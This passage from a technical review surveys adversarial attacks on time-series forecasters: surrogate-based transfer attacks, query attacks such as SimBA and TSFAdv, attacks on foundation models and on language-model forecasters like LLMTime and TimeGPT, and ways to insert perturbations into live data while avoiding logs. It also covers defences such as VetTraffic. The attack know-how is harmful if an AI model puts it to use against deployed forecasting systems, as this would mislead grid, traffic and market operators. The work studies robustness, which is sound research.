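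This was a hard test for transfer because Traffic had the weakest transfer of the three datasets and TimesNet was the weakest surrogate on it. FreTS or SegRNN might have been far better surrogates without the rule. The test also lacks white-box results for the other three models without the rule, so a transfer ratio would have no proper denominator.

### Why adding up gradients might help

Summing over overlapping windows resembles input diversity, which uses resized and padded images. Adding the windows' gradients tends to cancel the parts specific to one window and keep the parts they share.

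In a test on SegRNN with the ETT data, MI-TGAM did nearly all its damage after one round, so the summing probably matters more than the momentum or the repetition. However, this was a white-box test, and the researchers did not vary the number of rounds when they tested transfer.

Su and colleagues also plotted perturbations for three variables in one Traffic window. The MI-TGAM perturbations followed similar paths on all four surrogates, while those from the momentum method differed widely. They conclude that MI-TGAM finds weaknesses that different architectures share. One window is little evidence, but the conclusion is consistent with MI-TGAM's better transfer.

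The shared weakness may simply be that forecasts rise and fall with the readings. An attacker with this budget could raise every reading by 10% without using a surrogate or breaking the one-change rule. A forecaster with RevIN would then raise its whole forecast by 10%, for the same reason that it follows constant shifts. Su and colleagues describe MI-TGAM's perturbations as smoother and more regular than those of other attacks, so these perturbations may be closer to a uniform change. A control that raises or lowers all the readings together would be easy to add and would show how much of MI-TGAM's transfer depends on the surrogate.

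### A simple surrogate and old data

In an attack on forecasts for a Brazilian solar plant, the attacker had much less information. In *Photovoltaic Generation Forecast*, Santana, Silva and colleagues attacked an LSTM and a temporal convolutional network (TCN), a convolutional network that uses only past values. Both models used the previous 96 readings to forecast the output of one inverter, either 15 minutes or 24 hours ahead. The researchers trained the models on data from November 2019 to February 2020 and attacked them on data from March.

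The attacker had only the first two months of data and did not know what kind of model the plant used. The researchers trained a logistic regression on November's readings as the surrogate. They computed FGSM perturbations on December's readings, for which the true values were already known, so the attacker did not need future values. They then added these perturbations to the March inputs.

The table shows the resulting rise in RMSE, in per cent.

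| Target | Forecast | ε = 0.05 | ε = 0.1 | ε = 0.15 | ε = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 15 minutes ahead | 0.88 | 4.55 | 10.75 | 19.05 |
| TCN | 15 minutes ahead | 0.22 | 3.66 | 9.97 | 17.86 |
| LSTM | 24 hours ahead | 2.70 | 17.77 | 42.33 | 57.06 |
| TCN | 24 hours ahead | 4.20 | 21.03 | 50.24 | 77.99 |

The largest increase was in the TCN's RMSE, which rose from about 4.5 kW to 8.0 kW on an inverter whose output peaked at 43.5 kW that month. This 78% rise in RMSE does not mean that the forecast rose by 78%, so Santana and colleagues misread their result when they illustrate the danger with a forecast that changes from 10,000 W to 17,799 W.

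It is unclear how much the surrogate contributed. The gradient of a logistic regression with one output is always a multiple of its weights, so FGSM can produce only two perturbations, a fixed pattern of rises and falls or its opposite. The attacker chose between them using forecast errors from December, which need not match those in March, so the attacker was largely guessing which way to push the forecast.

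The way the error grows with ε fits this reading. If a forecast moves in proportion to ε and in a direction unrelated to its clean error, doubling ε should quadruple the added squared error. When ε doubled from 0.1 to 0.2, it grew by a factor of 3.8 to 5.2 across the four rows. Random noise would produce roughly the same growth, and Santana and colleagues did not test noise or a white-box attack. Their experiment shows that old data and a very simple surrogate are enough to disrupt these forecasts, but not that the surrogate was necessary.

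The attack might also be easier to notice than it looks on a chart. FGSM changes every reading with a nonzero gradient, and the plant normally produces nothing between 7 pm and 6 am, so a perturbed record could show power at midnight or negative power. A basic check would catch either.

### Learning to imitate an attack

In *Learn from Adversarial Examples*, Xiao, Yang and colleagues (2025) train a model to copy an attack rather than a forecaster. They start with nVITA, a query attack that changes only a few readings in each window. It alters and recombines a population of candidate perturbations and keeps those that damage the forecast most, which can take thousands of rounds of queries.

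The researchers record which readings nVITA changed in each window and by how much. They train a small convolutional network to predict both from the clean window. For a new window, this network chooses the readings most likely to be sensitive and supplies the changes, without querying the forecaster again.

Xiao and colleagues report that the method also works against forecasters other than the original target. The method differs from the transfer attacks above because the attacker never computes a forecaster's gradient. It should work best when forecasters are sensitive to the same few readings and respond to them in the same direction.

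## Which differences between forecasters stop an attack from carrying?

Two image classifiers usually receive the same picture, apart from some resizing, but two forecasters of the same quantity may have little input in common. One load forecaster might use a single region's hourly load for the past day, while another uses four weeks of quarter-hourly load from ten regions, along with temperatures and public holidays.

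A perturbation that harms one can fail to harm the other for three reasons. Let δ be the change to the recorded data, and let P stand for everything the target does to prepare its input, such as selecting series and hours, cleaning them and rescaling them. If P is linear, the target's forecast moves by approximately

d = J·P·δ,

where J is the Jacobian, the matrix of the forecast's sensitivities to its inputs.

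- *The perturbation never arrives.* Pδ is zero because the target doesn't read the altered data or removes the change first.
- *The target is insensitive.* The change arrives, but d is close to zero.
- *The direction is harmless.* The forecast moves, but towards the true value.

A larger perturbation budget can make an attack succeed against a forecaster that responds only weakly to the altered data. It can also make the attack succeed when the perturbation pushes the forecast toward the true value, because a forecast that moves by more than twice its clean error overshoots and ends up less accurate than before. A larger budget doesn't help if the target doesn't use the altered data.

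Error figures alone often leave it unclear why an attack transfers poorly. For example, the perturbations that Su and colleagues computed on iTransformer did far less damage to the other three models on the electricity data. All four models read the same series over the same 96 steps, so the other three did receive the perturbations. Their forecasts may have barely moved, or they may have moved further but often towards the truth. Measuring how far each forecast moved from its clean value would show which happened.

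Researchers have measured whether attacks transfer between forecasters that read different series and between forecasters with different architectures. For most of the other differences below, the evidence is either an explanation of how the difference could stop transfer or a test that attacked each model directly.

### Different series

A univariate forecaster predicts each series from that series' own past. A multivariate forecaster uses several series together, so one series' past can influence another's forecast. This allows an *indirect attack*, in which the attacker changes the forecast of a target series by altering only other series. For example, someone who wants to mislead a forecast of one share price could trade in other shares, which would be harder to detect than trading in the target share.

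*Robust Multivariate Time-Series Forecasting* tested indirect attacks on DeepVAR, a multivariate model that forecasts probability distributions. The model took 96 hours of electricity use by ten customers as input, and the attack targeted the forecast of the first customer's use 24 hours ahead. The researchers ran PGD on all the series, discarded the changes to the first customer's record, and kept only the changes to the other series that PGD had altered most in total. They measured harm by the quantile loss, averaged over nine quantile levels and divided by the size of the true values. Altering one other series raised this loss by 20%, altering five by 102%, and altering all nine by 190%. The attack could change any reading by up to half the largest value in the window, which is a very large budget.

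They then tested transfer from DeepAR, a univariate model. The attack on DeepVAR had selected customer 5 as the best single series to alter. The researchers therefore used DeepAR to compute a perturbation of customer 5's record, fed the altered record to DeepVAR, and measured the loss on customer 1's forecast:

| Input to DeepVAR | Loss for customer 1 |
|---|---|
| Clean | 0.288 |
| Customer 5's record altered using DeepAR | 0.322 |
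| Customer 5's record altered using DeepVAR | 0.390 |

The DeepAR perturbation added 0.034 to the loss and the DeepVAR perturbation added 0.102, a transfer ratio of one third, although the paper describes this result as non-transferability.

An attacker can't find the indirect attack with a univariate surrogate because the surrogate contains no link between the two customers. Suppose the target predicts customer 1's next reading as 0.7 times customer 1's last reading plus 0.3 times customer 5's. A univariate model of customer 1 doesn't take customer 5's readings as input, so its gradient for them is zero. A univariate model of customer 5 has a gradient for those readings, but only with respect to the error in customer 5's own forecast. If an attack based on that gradient raises customer 5's last reading by 10 kW, customer 1's forecast rises by 3 kW, but the attacker can't tell from the surrogate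 whether that increases or reduces customer 1's error.

The ratio of one third is uncertain. The transferred attack had an advantage because the researchers used DeepVAR itself to choose which customer's record to alter, whereas an attacker with only univariate models would have to guess. They also report no test with random noise, and changes this large might harm the forecast whatever their pattern. Elsewhere in the paper, the multivariate attack on one series raised the loss only from 0.285 to 0.341, apparently with the same settings. Against that increase, the transfer ratio would be about 0.6.

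The experiment also covers only indirect attacks. A univariate surrogate would provide a useful gradient if the attacker could alter customer 1's own record. An indirect attack computed on a multivariate surrogate has no effect on a univariate target, because the target doesn't take the altered series as input.

Even a white-box indirect attack can push a forecast in a harmless direction. On road-traffic data, DeepVAR's loss fell from 0.228 to 0.219 when the attack altered one other series and to 0.215 when it altered three, then rose to 0.277 with five. The attacker aimed to halve or double the model's own forecast without using the true values, so the attack could move the forecast closer to them. The two decreases are also small enough that they may be due to chance.

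### Sensors that the attacker cannot see

Traffic forecasting models often take readings from hundreds of road sensors and use a graph of the road network to combine each sensor's readings with its neighbours'. An attacker can therefore affect the forecast for one sensor indirectly, through many others. In *Practical Adversarial Attacks on Spatiotemporal Traffic Forecasting Models* (2022), attacking some sensors in the San Francisco Bay Area also reduced accuracy at neighbouring ones by up to about 47%. *Spatially Focused Attack against Spatiotemporal Graph Neural Networks* (2021) proposes an attack that alters a single sensor.

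An attacker may lack access to many of the readings the target model uses. In *Revisiting the Adversarial Robustness of Graph-Based Traffic Forecasting*, Zhang (2026) tested transfer under this condition among five graph-based architectures, using two datasets of road speeds and one of traffic flow. Each attack aimed at five connected sensors. The attacker estimated the missing readings by interpolation, choosing the values that varied most smoothly along the road network while matching the readings they could see.

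Attacks built on each surrogate increased the error of every other architecture on the attacked stretch of road, though by less than a white-box attack did. Transfer was about as strong with interpolated readings as with all the readings. However, Zhang found that attacks generally became stronger as the attacker observed more of the network, so interpolation probably doesn't fully make up for missing readings.

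The contrast with DeepAR suggests that missing connections between series are a bigger obstacle to transfer than missing values. Each of Zhang's surrogates modelled the links between sensors, and neighbouring roads often have similar speeds, which makes missing values easy to fill in. Interpolation would probably work less well for ten unrelated electricity customers. The attacks also differed, since Zhang's attacker altered sensors on the targeted road itself.

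An attacker did not need a good surrogate to choose which sensors to alter. Zhang compared four ways of choosing five sensors on two models and two datasets. Picking the sensors with the most connections on the public road graph caused the largest error in three of the four cases. For the STGCN model on Los Angeles data, the error was 40.2 mph with this method, 38.3 mph with sensors chosen by their gradients and 29.7 mph with sensors chosen at random.

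### Lookback length and sampling rate

If the surrogate reads the past 168 hours and the target reads only the past 24, the target never receives the changes to the first 144 hours. Changing inputs that the target ignores wastes part of an L2 budget, but not of an L∞ budget, which limits the change to each input separately.

If the surrogate has a 24-hour input window and the target has a 168-hour window, the attacker leaves the older readings unchanged. How much this weakens the attack depends on how much the target relies on those readings. If the target's weights are all positive and fall by 10% with each hour into the past, the latest 24 hours carry 92% of the total weight. An L∞ attack that raises all 24 readings then has 92% of the effect of raising all 168 equally. If the target relies mainly on the same hour one week earlier, the attack doesn't change the reading that most affects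 the forecast.

Zhang and colleagues found that foundation models were most sensitive to the readings closest to the forecast, which suggests that models with different window lengths often share the readings most useful to an attacker. They also found that extending the window from 128 to 512 readings, when PGD altered half of them, increased the error under attack more than sevenfold. An attack computed on a short-window surrogate could not exploit the extra readings. Its transfer ratio against a long-window target could therefore be low even if lengthening the target's window did not reduce the absolute harm.

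These results come from direct attacks. Mode and Hoque, Su and colleagues, and Zhang all used the same window length for surrogate and target, so their transfer tests don't measure the effect of using different lengths.

A difference in sampling rate can weaken or cancel a perturbation. Suppose the surrogate uses load readings taken every 15 minutes, and the target averages each group of four into an hourly value. With a limit of 2 MW per reading, the perturbation (+2, −2, +2, −2) averages to zero, and (+2, +2, +2, −2) averages to 1 MW. If the target instead keeps only the last reading of each hour, it discards three-quarters of the perturbed readings, but the rest keep their full perturbation.

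An attacker with an hourly surrogate can apply each hour's change to all four quarter-hour readings. If the target averages those four readings, the perturbation is unchanged. Smooth perturbations should therefore transfer between models with different sampling rates better than jagged ones, though this is inferred from arithmetic rather than from a transfer experiment.

### Calendar and weather

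Many forecasters also use the hour, the day of the week, holidays or the weather. A forecasting system normally takes the date and time from its own clock, so an attacker who tampers with meter readings can't change them. If an attack built on the surrogate perturbs the hour of day, that part of the perturbation never reaches the target. The same happens with temperature if the attacker alters one weather feed and the target uses another.

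Outside variables can also make the target less sensitive to its past readings. Suppose the surrogate's forecast moves by 0.9 MW for each 1 MW change in the last load, while the target relies more on temperature and moves by only 0.3 MW. Raising the last load by 10 MW moves the surrogate's forecast by 9 MW and the target's by 3 MW. A white-box attacker limited to the same 10 MW change in that reading would also move the target's forecast by 3 MW. The transfer ratio is therefore 1, which means the attack has carried completely even though it does little harm.

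An evaluator therefore has to let the transfer attack and the white-box attack alter the same inputs. If only the white-box attacker can change the temperature, a low ratio may reflect that extra access rather than a difference between the models. These effects follow from how the models use their inputs, but the transfer experiments above did not isolate them.

### Normalisation

If both forecasters use RevIN, a constant shift in the input carries over in full, as shown earlier, but it may not if their input windows differ in length. Suppose the attacker raises the last 24 hourly readings by 7 MW. A forecaster that reads only those 24 hours subtracts the whole shift and adds it back to the forecast, which rises by 7 MW. In a 168-hour window, the mean rises by only 1 MW, so subtracting it leaves the recent readings 6 MW higher and the older ones 1 MW lower. The network's forecast may continue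 this apparent rise or fall back towards the earlier level.

Forecasters also use different kinds of normalisation. Of the foundation models that Zhang and colleagues attacked, Chronos uses mean scaling and TabPFN-TS uses z-scores instead of RevIN. Mean scaling divides the readings by their average size s but doesn't subtract their mean. The forecast is

ŷ = s·g(x/s),

where g is the rest of the model. Raising every reading by 2% raises s by 2% and leaves x/s unchanged, so the forecast also rises by 2%, as it does with RevIN. A proportional change therefore carries fully between models with either method. A constant shift does not, because it changes x/s, and its effect on a mean-scaled model depends on what g has learned. If the developers fixed the scaling during training instead of recalculating it for each window, the model need not follow either kind of change.

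### Patches and discrete tokens

The transformers TimesFM, UniTS and Moirai group consecutive readings into patches and process each patch as a unit, while TimeMoE, Chronos and TabPFN-TS do not. Patching removes a perturbation only if the patching layer discards information. For example, averaging 16 readings into one number would remove any perturbation that sums to zero within the patch, but a layer that maps 16 readings to 16 or more numbers need not remove anything.

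The position of the patches may matter more. Zhang and colleagues found that Moirai was sensitive to readings at particular positions in the window across different datasets, and suggested that its patches may be the reason. An attacker who can alter only a few readings would target those positions in Moirai's window, but another model may not be sensitive to them. The attack would also be weaker if each reading had to carry the same perturbation in every window, because a reading's position changes each time the window moves forward.

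Chronos and TabPFN-TS sort the readings into a fixed set of bins, each represented by a discrete token. Small changes within a bin have no effect, so the usual gradient attacks don't work. Zhang and colleagues still increased both models' errors with a query attack, so discrete inputs make attacks harder to compute but don't prevent them.

A transfer attack gets around the missing gradient by using a surrogate with continuous inputs. The bins may then absorb the resulting perturbation or magnify it. Suppose each bin is 2 MW wide and the model treats every reading as the midpoint of its bin. With a perturbation of 0.5 MW:

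| Original reading | Altered reading | Value before | Value after | Effective change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 101.2 MW | 101.7 MW | 101 MW | 101 MW | 0 |
| 101.8 MW | 102.3 MW | 101 MW | 103 MW | 2 MW |

If readings are spread evenly within the bins, a quarter of them cross a boundary and change by 2 MW, so the average change is still 0.5 MW. Tokenization therefore doesn't reduce the average effect on a model that responds roughly linearly to these values, but it makes the effect on any one window less predictable. It could block the attack completely if the readings sit far from the boundaries, for example in a solar record with long runs of zeros.

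The attacker can do better by checking which readings lie close to a bin boundary, but this requires knowing the target's bins and scaling. With mean scaling, changing some readings also changes s, which can move the others into different bins. Zhang and colleagues attacked each model directly and did not transfer perturbations between models, so their results don't show how often bins stop an attack from a continuous surrogate.

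### Step-by-step and all-at-once forecasts

Some forecasters predict one step, feed that prediction back in as an input, and repeat, while others predict the whole horizon at once. Feeding predictions back lets the effect of a perturbation grow, shrink or change sign from one step to the next.

Suppose a step-by-step forecaster multiplies the last value by 0.95 each hour. Raising the last reading by 10 MW raises the next forecast by 9.5 MW and the forecast for hour 24 by 2.9 MW, since 0.95²⁴ ≈ 0.29. An all-at-once forecaster has a separate weight for each hour. If it has learned that the true rate is 0.9 per hour, its forecast for hour 24 rises by only 0.8 MW. The perturbation raises both forecasts for hour 24, but it raises the step-by-step model's nearly four times as much.

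Differences in how forecasters make predictions are more likely to change the size of the damage than to stop the attack. The attack can also push two models' forecasts in opposite directions if one model's multiplier is negative, because its effect on that model then alternates between raising and lowering the forecast.

In Zhang's white-box tests, the recurrent model DCRNN had the largest increase in error on all three datasets. On the San Francisco Bay Area speed data, its error rose from 2.0 to 29.0 mph, while no other model's exceeded 8.2 mph. It was also among the easiest targets for transfer. Accumulating errors could explain this, but DCRNN differs from the other models in several ways, so the tests don't isolate their effect.

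### Trees and classical statistical models

Tree-based forecasters often take a few summary values as inputs, such as the load one hour ago, the load one day ago and the average over the past week. Most individual readings then affect the forecast only through the weekly average, where an attack's mix of increases and decreases largely cancels out.

The values that do reach a tree must cross a threshold to change its forecast. Suppose a tree predicts 105 MW if the last load exceeds 100 MW and 95 MW otherwise. Raising the load from 97.0 to 97.5 MW does nothing, but raising it from 99.8 to 100.3 MW raises the forecast by 10 MW. A forest averages many trees with different thresholds, so its response is less abrupt. Its forecasts also can't exceed the highest value in its training data, which limits the damage.

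Attacks computed on neural networks often fooled tree-based classifiers in the experiments of Demontis and Djilani and their colleagues, so a model's lack of a gradient doesn't reliably stop an attack from carrying. But those results are about labels and don't show how far an attack would move a forecast.

Classical models can resist a transferred attack for a different reason. Simple exponential smoothing forecasts a weighted average of past readings, with weights α, α(1 − α), α(1 − α)² and so on, starting from the newest. The weights are positive and sum to 1 over a long history, so an L∞ attack that changes each reading by at most ε can move the forecast by at most ε.

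A perturbation from a neural network may mix rises and falls. If the signs alternate from one reading to the next, the smoothed forecast moves by only

ε·α/(2 − α).

This is a third of ε when α = 0.5 and a ninth when α = 0.2. The perturbation reaches the target, but the target responds only weakly to its pattern. By contrast, if a model repeats the reading from the same hour last week, its forecast moves by the full change to that reading and is unaffected by changes to any other. These results are exact for the formulas, but a real system might also refit its parameters to the altered data.

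### Cleaning the input

Operators often check or smooth data before it enters a forecaster. A range check removes impossible values, such as negative solar output. A median filter replaces each reading with the median of itself and its neighbours, which usually removes an isolated spike. A three-reading moving average reduces alternating changes of +2, −2 and +2 MW to 0.67 MW. These methods stop some patterns of attack much better than others, since all three can let a small constant shift through unchanged.

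An attacker who knows that the target applies a moving average can include it in the surrogate and compute the perturbation through it. This tends to produce smooth changes that survive the filter. Data cleaning is therefore most effective at preventing transfer when the attacker doesn't know how the target does it.

One way to clean a traffic network's data is to compare each sensor with its neighbours and replace suspicious readings with the neighbours' average. Zhang argues that this discards useful information and fails when the attacker has altered the neighbours too. If a road's true speed is 68 mph but the attacker has lowered all the nearby readings to 59 mph, the replacement will also be 59 mph.

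Zhang's alternative, *VetTraffic*, flags suspicious readings without replacing them. A detector compares each reading with those upstream and downstream and checks how it changes over time. The forecaster receives this evidence along with the reading, so it can give suspicious readings less weight. Zhang built the system on forecasters already adversarially trained against the same kind of attack.

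In one example, the attacker lowered readings on a stretch of road from 68.7 to 58.6 mph, imitating the start of congestion. The true speed was 68.1 mph, but the undefended model forecast 31 mph, the adversarially trained model 53.9 mph, and the model with VetTraffic 60.3 mph. The attack still shifted the forecast of the model with VetTraffic, so flagging made the target less sensitive to the perturbation but did not block it.

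VetTraffic produced lower error than adversarial training alone in 13 of 15 combinations of model and dataset, though the improvement was often modest. For Graph WaveNet on the Bay Area data, adversarial training reduced the error under attack from 41.1 to 14.3 mph, and VetTraffic reduced it further to 11.9 mph. The detector flagged 62% to 100% of attacked readings but none of the slowest quarter of genuine ones, so it was not simply flagging congestion.

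Zhang computed these attacks with full access to the model and the detector. An attacker whose surrogate lacked the detector would probably do less damage, but the tests didn't measure that difference. The tests also didn't compare flagging with overwriting, so the argument against overwriting remains untested.

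## What can an attacker do against a forecaster seen only from outside?

An attacker who cannot see inside a forecaster has to work out which changes to the input data will make its forecasts worse, and then get those changes into the data. In the transfer experiments described so far, researchers found the changes using a surrogate model trained on similar data. An attacker has more options if they can query the target or if its developers started from a publicly released model.

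### Where the perturbation can come from

| Source of the perturbation | What the attacker needs | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Surrogate trained on public data | A history of the same series or a similar one | The surrogate's sensitivities may differ from the target's |
| Copy trained on the target's answers | Many of the target's forecasts and the inputs behind them | The copy may match the forecasts but not the sensitivities |
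| Direct queries | Forecasts for inputs of the attacker's choice | The number of queries |
| Public weights | The released model that the target runs or started from | Fine-tuning, and unknown preparation of the data |

Training a surrogate is easier in forecasting than in most classification tasks because nobody has to label the data, as they would photographs for an image classifier. In a load record, the hours after each window show what the forecast should have been. Load, traffic, weather and price records are also often public. The surrogate may still use different inputs from the target or respond to them differently, and the attacker can't check this without seeing some of the target's forecasts.

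An attacker who collects enough of the model's forecasts can train a copy of it. Papernot and colleagues copied digit classifiers that returned only a label for each image, and a forecast contains much more information than a label. If a linear forecaster takes 168 hourly loads as input and predicts 24, the answers to 169 suitable queries determine all 4,032 of its weights. For a neural network, the attacker could use the same number of queries to estimate only how the forecast responds to small changes around one input window.

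Some grid operators publish their forecasts, so an attacker could also collect answers without sending any queries. But a copy trained only on ordinary data can be accurate and still be a poor surrogate. Suppose the target predicts the next load as 2x₃ − x₂, where x₃ is the newest reading and x₂ the one before it, and the copy predicts x₃. The two forecasts are nearly equal while the load changes slowly, but raising x₂ lowers the target's forecast and has no effect on the copy's. Papernot and colleagues reduced this problem by querying their target with altered images as well as ordinary ones. Mode and Hoque, Su and colleagues, and Santana and colleagues all trained their forecasting surrogates on recorded data, so their results don't show how well a surrogate trained on a target's forecasts would work.

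A copy could help an attacker by reproducing the target's systematic errors, which an ordinary surrogate trained on the true loads is unlikely to share. For example, if the target usually forecasts too low on Monday mornings, a copy will learn to do the same, and the attacker can then guess which way to push the forecast.

The attacker can also combine these sources. For example, Xiao and colleagues trained a network to imitate a query attack, and it needs far fewer queries than the original attack. The attacker could also query the target to see whether a transferred perturbation raises or lowers its forecast, but would still need an estimate of the future value to know which direction adds error.

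### How query attacks work

Zeroth-order optimisation (ZOO) estimates the input gradient from forecasts alone. For each reading in the window, it compares the loss when the reading is raised slightly with the loss when it is lowered by the same amount. A window of 128 readings therefore takes 256 queries per gradient estimate, and each step of the attack needs a new estimate. Like PGD, ZOO needs a random start if the loss is the distance from the clean forecast.

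SimBA (Simple Black-box Attack) tries small steps in random directions and keeps those that raise the loss, without estimating a gradient. It draws each direction from a fixed list and tries the opposite step only if the first fails. It uses each direction at most once, so a list of 128 directions takes at most about 256 queries. With that same loss, the early steps determine whether the attack pushes the forecast up or down, much as PGD's random start does.

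The directions SimBA tries can be single readings, smooth waves across the whole window, or wavelets, which are short patterns of rises and falls. Zhang and colleagues compared all three on foundation models and found that wavelets did the most damage and smooth waves the least. ZOO was weaker than SimBA, but the researchers limited it to 500 queries, too few for two full gradient estimates on a window of 128 readings. PGD, which used the models' true gradients, took 300 steps.

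*TSFAdv*, published at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, uses at most 200 queries. It builds on natural evolution strategies, a method that sends the target several randomly altered copies of a window and averages the alterations, giving more weight to those that did more harm. The average approximates the gradient, but only roughly when there are few queries and many readings. *TSFAdv* therefore studies which frequencies in the series the forecasters are sensitive to and uses the results to guide the random changes, so the attack has less to learn from its queries.

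*TSFAdv* reports median improvements of 38.78% in dynamic time warping distance and 26.47% in slope misalignment in tests on seven architectures. These figures are presumably relative to earlier query attacks, so they don't measure how much forecast errors rose. The paper also reports that existing defences are ineffective against changes made in the frequency domain.

### Six foundation models

Zhang and colleagues attacked six foundation models using the officially released weights, with no further training. PGD worked on only four of them because Chronos and TabPFN-TS turn readings into discrete tokens. The table shows the lowest and highest average RED across eight datasets. A RED of 1 means the attack doubled the model's error.

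| Model | PGD | SimBA |
|---|---|---|
| TimesFM | 14.59 to 48.79 | 0.96 to 3.99 |
| TimeMoE | 0.04 to 0.81 | 0.37 to 1.60 |
| UniTS | 0.06 to 1.46 | −0.01 to 0.23 |
| Moirai | 0.31 to 1.63 | 0.06 to 0.72 |
| Chronos | – | 0.05 to 1.11 |
| TabPFN-TS | – | 0.52 to 2.50 |

PGD increased TimesFM's error by 15 to 49 times its clean value, while SimBA increased it by 1 to 4 times. Depending on the dataset, PGD added roughly 10 to 29 times as much error as SimBA, so having this model's gradients helps an attacker a great deal. TimesFM was among the most accurate of the six models on clean data.

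TimeMoE shows the opposite pattern, with SimBA doing more damage than PGD on all eight datasets even though PGD had full access to the model. A robust model would have resisted both attacks, so PGD's low scores more likely mean that the gradients are misleading. TimeMoE is a mixture of experts, in which a gating layer sends each input to a few of many subnetworks. Zhang and colleagues suggest that this gating disrupts the gradient. A gradient describes what happens while the choice of subnetworks stays the same, so it can miss the larger jumps that occur when the gating layer sends a changed input to different ones.

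The evidence for robustness is stronger for UniTS, which SimBA barely affected and PGD affected moderately. Zhang and colleagues credit its training on several tasks at once, but they did not compare it with a version trained only on forecasting.

These averages cover a wide range of budgets. The attacks altered between a quarter and all of the window, and the limit on each change ranged from a quarter of the window's variance to the full variance. This limit is hard to interpret because variance is in squared units. For a load with a standard deviation of 10 MW, a quarter of the variance would allow a change of 25 MW, or 2.5 standard deviations. For a series with a standard deviation of 0.1, it would allow a change of only 0.0025, or a fortieth of a standard deviation. Unless the researchers rescaled the data first, differences between datasets may partly reflect the units. Comparisons between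 models on the same dataset don't have this problem.

Queries were almost as useful as gradients for some targeted attacks. When the target was half of TimesFM's original forecast across the whole horizon, SimBA, which uses only queries, closed 61% of the distance to the target on average, while PGD, which uses gradients, closed 70%. SimBA also closed 60% of the distance for TimeMoE and 69% for TabPFN-TS, but it pushed the forecasts of UniTS and Chronos further from the target. SimBA failed on all six models when the aim was to shift only the last quarter of the horizon. An attacker who can only query a model could therefore distort the general level of some forecasts but would struggle to change chosen hours without changing the rest.

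In the first version of the study, from May 2025, Zhang and colleagues tested each model only with attacks computed on that model. In the revised version, from December 2025, they report weak transfer between foundation models and interpret this as a sign that the models fail in different ways.

Weak transfer can still be harmful when the target is as fragile as TimesFM. On electricity data, PGD's average RED for that model was 27.25, so a transferred attack that doubled the model's error would have a transfer ratio of only 0.04.

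### Forecasters built on language models

Liu and colleagues attacked forecasters that outsiders can often only query. They tested LLMTime, which presents a series to a general language model as text, with GPT-3.5, GPT-4, LLaMa 2 and Mistral. They also tested Time-LLM, which adapts GPT-2 to forecasting, and TimeGPT, a commercial model pretrained on time series. Each forecaster took 96 values as input and predicted the next 48. The attacker could query the forecaster and change each input value by 2% of the dataset's mean, but had no access to the forecaster's parameters, its training data or the true future values.

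The attack pushes the forecast toward random noise. It adds a small random signal to the window, measures how the distance between the forecast and the noise changes, and divides that change by each entry of the signal to approximate a gradient. It then uses only the signs of the result. Because the change in distance is a single number, these signs either all match those of the random signal or are all reversed. With one random signal, the attack therefore chooses between a random pattern of rises and falls and its mirror image. Two queries per window would be enough, though Liu and colleagues don't report how many they used.

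The table shows some of their results as mean squared errors.

| Forecaster | Data | Clean | Gaussian noise | Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLMTime with GPT-4 | Istanbul traffic | 0.805 | 0.883 | 1.417 |
| LLMTime with Mistral | Istanbul traffic | 0.826 | 1.054 | 1.744 |
| TimeGPT | Istanbul traffic | 1.890 | 1.848 | 1.918 |
| TimeGPT | Exchange rates | 0.256 | 0.329 | 0.578 |
| TimeGPT | Electricity transformers (ETTh1) | 0.059 | 0.059 | 0.060 |
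| iTransformer | Exchange rates | 0.034 | 0.044 | 0.049 |
| TimesNet | Exchange rates | 0.056 | 0.065 | 0.062 |

The attack more than doubled the error in two of these cases and hardly changed it in others. A random pattern should have small effects, because its rises and falls largely cancel. The large effects are harder to explain. The researchers may have repeated the procedure for each window, or some language models may be very sensitive to small changes in their input numbers.

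Liu and colleagues conclude that forecasters based on language models are less robust than ordinary ones such as iTransformer and TimesNet. Their results mostly support this, but some of the difference could come from unequal training on the datasets. The two ordinary models had trained on all of each dataset, Time-LLM on a tenth of it, and LLMTime and TimeGPT on none of it.

### When the weights are public

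If a service runs a released model unchanged, the attacker can download the same model and develop the attack on it. The attack then doesn't need to transfer between models, so the white-box results for TimesFM are the relevant ones. The attacker still has to know which model the service runs and how it prepares the data, because a different lookback window or cleaning step can weaken the attack.

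Public weights also remove the limit on queries, because an attacker can run SimBA on a private copy of TimeMoE without paying for access or appearing in anyone's logs. Misleading gradients therefore give little protection once the weights are public. A hosted model shared by many customers offers some of the same opportunity, because an attacker with an ordinary account can query the same model that makes the victim's forecasts.

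Many companies fine-tune a public model on their own data, which changes its weights. Most of the evidence on whether this protects the model from an attacker who has the public version comes from images and video. *With Great Backbones Comes Great Adversarial Transferability* (2025) studied image models built on public pretrained networks. Attacks that used only the public network did more damage than strong query attacks and almost as much as white-box attacks. *Transferable Adversarial Attacks on SAM and Its Downstream Models* describes attacks that use only SAM, an open model that outlines objects in images, against models fine-tuned from it. *From Pretrain to Pain* extends the idea to video models, with an attacker who doesn't know the victim's task or training data and sends no queries.

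These results fit the theory of gradient alignment. If fine-tuning adds a change to the input gradient that is perpendicular to the original gradient and half as long, the alignment between the public model and the fine-tuned one is still 0.89. A perpendicular change as long as the original gradient would lower the alignment to 0.71, still far above the values researchers measured between separately trained image networks.

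Fine-tuning could matter more for forecasters because it also changes their errors. If the public model's forecast is too high and the fine-tuned version's is slightly too low, a small perturbation that worsens the public model's forecast may make the fine-tuned one more accurate. Researchers could measure this by computing attacks on a public foundation model and applying them to versions fine-tuned on different amounts of data. Liu and colleagues attacked Time-LLM only through queries, so their results don't show what an attacker could do with GPT-2's public weights.

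Fine-tuning on adversarial examples is meant to make the model less sensitive to them, not just to change it. Zhang and colleagues report in the revised version of their paper that a simple form of this fine-tuning made foundation models substantially more robust with little overhead, even when the examples came from another domain.

### Getting the changes into a live record

Most of these experiments let the attacker alter any part of the input window. In a working system, the attacker needs write access to the data, such as control of a meter, a sensor feed or a stored file. Some records are also easy to check against other sources. For example, if an attacker changed a published exchange rate by 2%, anyone who compared it with another provider's figure would notice.

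The attacker may also be unable to change readings that the system has already recorded. If a forecaster uses the last 168 hourly readings, an attacker who starts tampering now needs a week to alter all of them, and has to choose each change before seeing later readings. Attacks can still be worthwhile because the newest readings often influence the forecast most.

An attacker also gets far fewer queries if the forecaster runs only on its operator's live data. A model that forecasts once an hour would take more than eight days to answer 200 queries, and the input window would change between queries. Methods like *TSFAdv* and SimBA therefore suit services that accept any input a user sends, or private copies of a public model.

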